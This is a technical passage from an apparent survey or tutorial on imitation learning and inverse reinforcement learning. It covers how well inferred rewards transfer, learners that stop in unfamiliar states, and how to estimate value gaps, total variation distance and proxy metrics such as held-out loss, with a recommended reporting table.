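Before the roadworks, the two rewards give every policy the same value, so no amount of data would be enough to tell them apart. Afterwards, a robot trained on the reward for turning keeps turning left and delivers only 20% of its parcels, which is no better than a cloned policy.

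*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that this problem can arise with any change in the transition probabilities if the expert's behaviour depends only on the average reward for each action, as it does here. For each such change, some reward that fits the old behaviour has the wrong optimal policies in the new environment.

A change in the discount factor causes a similar failure. Suppose an inferred reward is 0.9 for entering a room and -1 at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, these cancel out. With a discount factor of 0.5, the robot gains 0.4 on every visit, so it may keep returning to the room for no good reason.

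### Rewards that carry over

An inferred reward avoids these failures if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward in every environment where the learner might work. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the established name for such rewards, "disentangled". Finding one usually requires demonstrations from more than one environment. In the example, a single recording of the expert turning right after the roadworks would rule out the reward for turning.

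For experts with an entropy bonus, demonstrations from two sufficiently different environments can be enough to learn a reward that transfers to a new one, and *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this result to a limited number of demonstrations. One environment can be enough if the new environment differs only slightly from it. For example, if the success rate on the left had fallen only to 80%, turning left would still have been best under both rewards in the table.

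Demonstrations in a second environment take time, and some environments give the learner no new information. Repainting the depot, for instance, wouldn't help distinguish a reward for turning from one for deliveries. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environment for the expert's next demonstration from a fixed set. The learner first goes through the environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. After that, it always picks the one where the best policy depends most on parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

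After n rounds, the loss from planning with the inferred reward is at most of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, in every environment in the set, and this rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is optimal with a known entropy bonus. It also requires a first phase whose length grows quickly with the horizon, although a much shorter one worked in the experiments. In environments outside the set, the loss may never fall to zero, because the available demonstrations may contain no information about a part of the reward that matters there.

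Often only one set of demonstrations is available, and the learner has to choose among the rewards that fit it. In their work on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli distinguish three ways to choose. To compare them, suppose the robot's possible rewards are all the mixtures of the two in the table, from rewarding only deliveries to rewarding only turning.

- Many existing methods accept any reward that fits. If it is mostly for turning, the robot turns left after the roadworks.
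- A cautious method minimises the largest possible loss. It turns left 43% of the time, which keeps the loss below 0.18 whichever mixture is true.
- An averaging method minimises the average loss. If every mixture is equally likely, the average reward gives left a value of 0.55 and right 0.6, so the robot turns right.

Lazzati and Metelli prefer averaging, and derive a formula for the average reward, or centroid, so that the learner plans only once. The result still depends on how the possible rewards are weighted. They show that a common choice, which treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, implicitly favours some expert policies over others before any demonstrations are observed, and they propose weightings that don't. However, no weighting adds information about the expert. In the example, averaging would send the robot left if the mixtures closer to a pure reward for turning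 were more likely.

### Training for the worst case, or stopping

Agrawal and colleagues work with data from only one environment and prepare the learner for small changes to it. They choose the policy that imitates the expert best when an adversary may alter the transition probabilities within a set limit. In the simpler version of their method, the adversary moves some probability towards the states where the learner imitates worst, so training gives those states more weight. In three simulated environments, the resulting policies performed much better under altered dynamics than standard policies did. But the training data contain expert actions only for demonstrated states, so a robot can't learn from this method what to do in a street the expert never used.

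Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, therefore let the learner give up. They point out that if the new environment contains only unfamiliar states, even unlimited demonstrations from the old one don't determine the expert's actions there. Besides ordinary demonstrations from the old environment, their learner gets recordings of the expert in the new environment that show the states but not the actions, such as dashcam footage without the steering commands. For a deterministic expert, their algorithm SeqRejectron works as follows:

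1. It keeps every candidate policy that agrees with all the demonstrations, and picks one of them to act.
2. It uses the recordings to select a few of the others as validators. Whichever remaining candidate is the true expert, some validator should nearly always disagree with the acting policy by the time the expert does.
3. It runs the acting policy and stops as soon as any validator would choose a different action.

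Suppose all the remaining candidates steer alike on dry roads but differently on ice. The car then drives normally until it reaches the first icy bend where a validator disagrees, and there it pulls over.

Goel and colleagues prove that the learner rarely stops in the old environment and that, in the new one, it does almost as well as the expert until it stops. For deterministic experts, the amount of data grows with log|Π|/ε², where Π is the set of candidate policies, and not directly with the length of the episode. With 1,000 candidates and 95% confidence, their bound requires about a million demonstrations and as many recordings to keep both the stopping rate and the loss, as a share of the largest possible cost, below 10%. For experts that randomise, any method that must follow one of the candidate policies can need on the order of 1/ε³ demonstrations.

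Stopping must also be safe. A car can stop safely on a quiet road, but a surgical robot can't stop safely halfway through an incision. The loss is counted only until the learner stops, so a delivery robot that stopped at the depot gate every morning after the roadworks would have zero loss despite making no deliveries.

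## Estimating the two measures in practice

When the reward is known, we can estimate the learner's value by running it and averaging the returns. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of a single return is at most 0.5, so the average over 1,000 episodes has a standard error of at most 0.5/√1000, or 0.016. If we also estimate the expert's value from 1,000 episodes, the standard error of the value gap is at most about 0.022. These bounds don't depend on the number of states, because each episode contributes only one number. Total variation distance (TV) is usually harder to estimate, because it is the largest difference in probability over all events, and we have to identify that event from the data.

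### What it costs to measure a value gap

A simulator can easily run 1,000 episodes, but on a real robot someone has to watch every run and put the objects back by hand. With ten runs per policy, the standard error of a success rate can be 16 percentage points, so a policy that succeeds seven times may be no better than one that succeeds five times. Averages are also a poor guide to rare failures. After 1,000 episodes without an accident, the accident rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

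Choosing the best of many policies by their measured returns makes the chosen policy look better than it is. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) saved up to 40 versions of each policy during training, ran each version for 50 simulated episodes and reported the highest success rate. If all 40 versions had a true success rate of 70%, the highest measured rate would still average about 83%. Estimating the chosen policy's return from new episodes alone removes this bias.

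Choosing policies by return also uses information that an imitator isn't supposed to have. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) criticised this standard practice because anyone who knew the reward could train on it directly. Some policies chosen this way got clearly higher returns than the expert they were meant to copy, and the researchers attributed this to the selection method. The practice is consistent with the field's wider use of reward-based measures, which *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) found were the most common.

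If the recordings include rewards but nobody can run the learner, one can estimate the learner's value by reweighting each recorded episode by how much more likely it is under the learner than under the expert. This fails when the learner does things that the expert never does. The delivery robot that always turns right has no episode in common with the expert that always turns left, so every weight is zero and the robot's estimated value is zero, although its true value is 0.9.

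When no reward is available, someone has to judge the outcomes or find a proxy. Human raters can count deliveries, but a rater who prefers smooth driving may favour a robot that drives smoothly and delivers late. A reward that comes with a simulator may also differ from what the demonstrator wanted. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) uses a door-opening task in which the reward is highest when the door is fully open, but the people demonstrating the task sometimes stopped slightly earlier.

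### When total variation distance is easy to estimate

If the expert is deterministic, one can estimate the trajectory TV from demonstrations that the learner did not train on, without running the learner. One multiplies together the probabilities that the learner gives to the expert's actions in each episode, then averages over episodes:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P^{\pi_E},P^{\pi})=1-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_E}\Big[\prod_{h=1}^{H}\pi_h(a_h\mid s_h)\Big]$$

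The delivery robot turns left on 80% of mornings and hands over the parcel on 90% of its arrivals. The product is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 on days when the expert reached the customer and 0.8 on days when the expert got stuck. The average is 0.728, so the TV is 1 − 0.728 = 0.272, which matches the value we found earlier by comparing trajectories. Each episode contributes one number between 0 and 1, so 1,000 demonstrations give a standard error of at most 0.016. The TV also bounds the value gap under any reward that depends on the recorded trajectory.

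A similar formula works for an expert that randomises, if its action probabilities are known:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P^{\pi_E},P^{\pi})=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_E}\Big[\max\Big(0,\;1-\prod_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\pi_h(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{E,h}(a_h\mid s_h)}\Big)\Big]$$

This is the usual situation when one language model learns from another, because both models assign a probability to every token. For long texts, though, the TV is often too close to 1 to be useful. A student that assigns a probability of 0.99 to each token of a deterministic teacher has a TV of 0.99996 over 1,000 tokens. The average TV per token, which is 0.01 here, is then a better way to tell students apart.

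If a deterministic expert can answer queries, we can estimate the trajectory TV by running the learner and asking the expert which action it would take in each state the learner visits. The share of episodes with at least one disagreement is an unbiased estimate of the TV. If 1,000 episodes contain no disagreement, the TV is at most 0.003 with 95% confidence.

### When there are only samples

A human expert usually varies their actions and can't state the probabilities, so the evaluator has to estimate both distributions from recordings. Estimating the TV to within ε by comparing frequencies over k possible outcomes takes on the order of k/ε² samples from each distribution. The best possible methods reduce this by a factor of about log k. For a million state-action pairs at one step and an error of 0.1, comparing frequencies takes about 100 million episodes and the best methods take about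 7 million, ignoring constants.

With too few samples, the estimated TV between identical policies is well above its true value of 0. Suppose two copies of the same robot visit a million state-action pairs with equal probability. After 1,000 episodes each, their samples have about one pair in common, and the estimated TV is 0.999. The estimate is still 0.52 after a million episodes and 0.06 after 100 million.

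In continuous spaces, no exact state recurs, so the raw samples look disjoint however many there are. Dividing each measurement into bins restores some overlap, but an arm with six joints and ten bins per joint has a million combinations. Wider bins require fewer samples but hide any differences within a bin.

A classifier avoids having to estimate every probability. Suppose it sees equal numbers of expert and learner episodes and says which policy produced each one. Let B be the set of episodes that it attributes to the learner, and A its accuracy on episodes that it did not train on. Then

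$$A=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big(P^{\pi}(B)-P^{\pi_E}(B)\big)\le\tfrac12\big(1+\mathrm{TV}\big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{TV}\ge 2A-1$$

An accuracy of 75% therefore means a TV of at least 0.5. If the 75% was measured on 1,000 new episodes, the lower bound is about 0.45 at 95% confidence. An accuracy of 50% doesn't show that the TV is small, since a better classifier might be more accurate.

The bound applies only to the classifier's input. In the corridor with two crates, a classifier given one crate at a time does no better than guessing. A classifier given both can label every episode with a change of side as the learner's and every other episode as the expert's. It correctly labels all of the expert's episodes and half of the learner's, so its accuracy is 75% and the bound is 0.5, which equals the true TV.

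A classifier can also succeed for reasons that have nothing to do with the task. In Orsini and colleagues' human recordings, people decided when to stop, while the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps. A classifier given each episode's length could distinguish many human episodes from the learner's, even if the learner opened the door perfectly.

The Wasserstein distance still works when samples don't overlap. But in more than two dimensions, its worst-case sampling error shrinks only as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of samples and d is the number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving that error takes about 1,000 times as many samples.

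Two other substitutes need only demonstrations held out from training. The first is the average negative log-probability that the learner gives to the expert's actions. This loss equals the KL divergence, with the expert as the first argument, plus the expert's entropy, which measures how random its actions are. A deterministic expert with a finite set of actions has zero entropy, so an average loss of 0.02 per episode guarantees a TV of at most 0.02. A human expert's entropy is unknown, so we can use the loss to tell which of two learners is closer to the expert in KL, but not how close either one is.

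The second is the average difference between the learner's actions and the expert's in the recorded states. Engineers often use it for robots because it works with continuous actions, but it doesn't account for where an error would lead.

### How well the substitutes predict return

In the most thorough early test, the Wasserstein distance between the learner's states and the expert's was a promising substitute for the return. Hussenot and colleagues trained more than 10,000 agents on nine simulated control tasks, using behavioural cloning, adversarial imitation and primal Wasserstein imitation. They then simulated 100 practitioners, each of whom tried 25 random settings and picked a policy without seeing the reward. Picking the policy with the smallest distance gave about the expert's return on average, even when the practitioner also had to choose the algorithm.

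Picking by squared action error did worse, although it still reached at least 75% of the expert's return for some algorithms and tasks. It also favoured behavioural cloning where another algorithm was better, because cloning minimises that error. The learned reward was usually an even worse guide. In adversarial imitation, this reward changes throughout training, so the same score may mean different things early and late. In *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024), for example, the learned return rose and then fell during training on three walking and hopping tasks, while the true return followed a different pattern.

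Another option is to choose the settings on a similar task whose reward is known. This worked less well on average than the distance between states, and sometimes failed badly. With adversarial imitation, settings chosen on a one-legged hopping robot earned 6% of the expert's return on a humanoid, compared with 110% for settings chosen on the humanoid itself. (A random policy counts as 0% on this scale.)

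These demonstrations came from trained programs, and Orsini and colleagues found that such results may not carry over to human demonstrations. They trained over 500,000 adversarial imitators on ten tasks and scored them all by the simulator's reward. Different learned rewards worked best for program and human demonstrations.

Orsini and colleagues also found that a robot can get a high return without imitating the expert. In several tasks the episode ends when the robot falls over, so a learned reward that is always positive favors staying upright, whether or not the robot moves like the expert. That reward did much better than the alternatives until they changed the set-up to remove the advantage of long episodes, which suggests that much of its success came from that advantage.

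Even in 2021, held-out loss was a poor guide to the performance of policies trained on human demonstrations. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) reports that Mandlekar and colleagues found that the version of a policy with the lowest held-out loss could perform 50 to 100% worse than the best version. Picking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates this difference, but not enough to explain it.

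Cowling then studied the question on a real robot arm that had to pick up a green ball from among red ones and drop it in a basket. He trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations and ran 82 trained policies 930 times in total. Within each kind, policies with lower action error on 25 held-out demonstrations tended to succeed more often, with rank correlations between error and success from −0.23 to −0.88. But the number of training demonstrations predicted success about as well, and among policies trained on the same demonstrations, the error had no clear relation to success.

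Across the different kinds of policy trained on 200 demonstrations, those with lower errors tended to succeed less often. The one with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of its 110 runs over all training sets, and in 96% of them the arm never moved. People tend to wait a moment before they start a demonstration, so a policy that holds still gets those frames right. Every demonstrator eventually moved, so the recordings contain no example of an arm that never starts. When Cowling cut the initial waits from the training data, success rose from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70, while the held-out scores became slightly worse.

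The study covers one task in one laboratory, and part of the reversal comes from measuring the error over a different number of future steps for different policies. Action error was also informative once the arm had started. For SmolVLA, a pretrained model that often failed to start, the rank correlation between action error and success was −0.81 in the runs that did start.

For policies that generate actions by removing noise, held-out loss and action error can move in opposite directions. The loss measures how well the network repairs a deliberately corrupted demonstration, not how good its final action is. In Cowling's experiments, the loss rose two- to fivefold during training while action error fell by up to 29%. The loss was lowest at the first saved version, so using it to decide when to stop training would have selected that version.

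Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, also found that the two substitutes rank policies differently. They trained policies on eight simulated two-armed tasks, with ten training runs per task and 12 saved versions per run, and measured each version's success over 200 episodes. The average rank correlation with success was 0.52 for low held-out loss and −0.22 for low squared action error, but the 95% intervals were wide (0.01 to 0.93 and −0.62 to 0.20).

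One of their experiments shows how average error can hide the mistakes that matter. They added noise to a policy that packs a box, either a little to all its actions or more only at critical moments, such as lining up the lid. The average squared error changed by about 2.5% in both cases, but the success rate fell by 4 percentage points in the first case and 40 in the second.

Kim and colleagues propose a score that ignores any deviation within the usual range of differences between demonstrations in similar states. It multiplies the scores of successive steps, so steps after a large deviation count for less. Its average correlation with success was 0.83 on the simulated tasks, and in 1,800 runs on a real arm it ranked policies better than held-out loss or action error did. However, these results used settings specific to each task. Averaged over three sources of held-out recordings, its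 correlation in simulation fell from 0.80 to 0.69 when all tasks shared the same settings. Someone who can't run the robot may not know which settings to choose.

Measuring errors in the states the learner visits doesn't fully solve the problem, because some mistakes lower the score more than others. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained learners to cross a grid of four rooms using demonstrations that over-represented one room or action. In one such test, ordinary cloning chose a wrong action on 8.7% of its steps and scored 91 out of 100. Another method chose wrongly on only 7.9% of steps but got the same score, while the paper's own method scored 95 with mistakes on 8.3%. On simulated walking and running tasks from the D4RL benchmark, Seo and colleagues describe the correlation between squared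 action error and score as weak, but they only plot it and give no coefficient.

Some results are more favourable. In Foster and colleagues' Walker2d experiment, an estimate of the Hellinger distance between trajectories tracked the return well. *DataMIL* (2025) used a proxy to choose the most useful tenth of a training set for four simulated robot tasks. The resulting policies did only slightly worse than policies trained on data chosen by real success rates.

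The studies also differ in how hard their policies are to rank. Hussenot and colleagues tested each substitute on policies spread evenly from poor to good, while Cowling's policies with the same training data were often nearly equal in quality. A substitute that is good at rejecting a broken policy can still be useless for choosing between two that work. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) leaves out action accuracy because high accuracy doesn't necessarily mean high reward.

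### Agreement and accuracy in distillation

In distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher's outputs, both measures are easy to compute. Agreement is the share of questions that the two models answer the same way, and accuracy is the share that each gets right. Their accuracies can differ by at most the share of questions they answer differently. If they agree on 95% of questions and the teacher scores 80%, the student must score between 75% and 85%.

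A teacher and student with equal accuracy can still disagree often. If both score 80% but make their mistakes on different questions, they agree on only 60%. Someone who checked only the scores might replace the teacher with the student and find that 40% of the answers had changed.

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measured the two separately for neural networks. Students often differed considerably from their teachers, even when they had the capacity to match them exactly, and difficulties in training were a main reason. Closer agreement didn't always make a student more accurate. A student can score higher than a teacher with the same architecture, and it would lose that advantage if it agreed with the teacher perfectly. A student that always agreed with Sriraman and colleagues' noisy teacher would have got every mathematics problem wrong.

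### What to report

What an evaluation can establish depends on whether the evaluator can run the learner, knows the reward, or can ask the expert.

| Access | What to report about return | What to report about behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Learner can be run, reward known | Value gap and standard error, from episodes not used to choose the policy | How often each kind of failure occurs |
| Learner can be run, reward unknown | Human ratings of a random sample of episodes | Wasserstein distance between states, and the classifier's lower bound on TV |
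| Learner can be run, deterministic expert answers queries | Bound on the value gap from TV | Share of episodes with at least one disagreement |
| Action probabilities of both policies known | Accuracy on the task, if there is an answer key | TV over whole trajectories and per step |
| Demonstrations only | Bound from TV if the expert is deterministic and actions are discrete, otherwise nothing reliable | Held-out log-probability, or action error and the number of future steps it covers |

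Any distance estimated from samples needs a baseline. The simplest baseline is the distance between two halves of the expert's demonstrations, measured the same way and with the same number of episodes as in the main comparison. If the halves are 0.3 apart and the learner is 0.32 from the expert, the data barely distinguish the learner from the expert. Evaluators should also report whether anyone used the reward to choose the algorithm, its settings or when to stop training, because a user without a reward couldn't repeat that choice.

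For real robots, Cowling recommends reporting the overall success rate, how often the robot fails to start, and its success rate when it does start. With 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of all runs and the other pretrained model, π0.5, in 73%. Among runs where the arm moved, the rates were 71% and 73%, so SmolVLA's main problem was failing to start.
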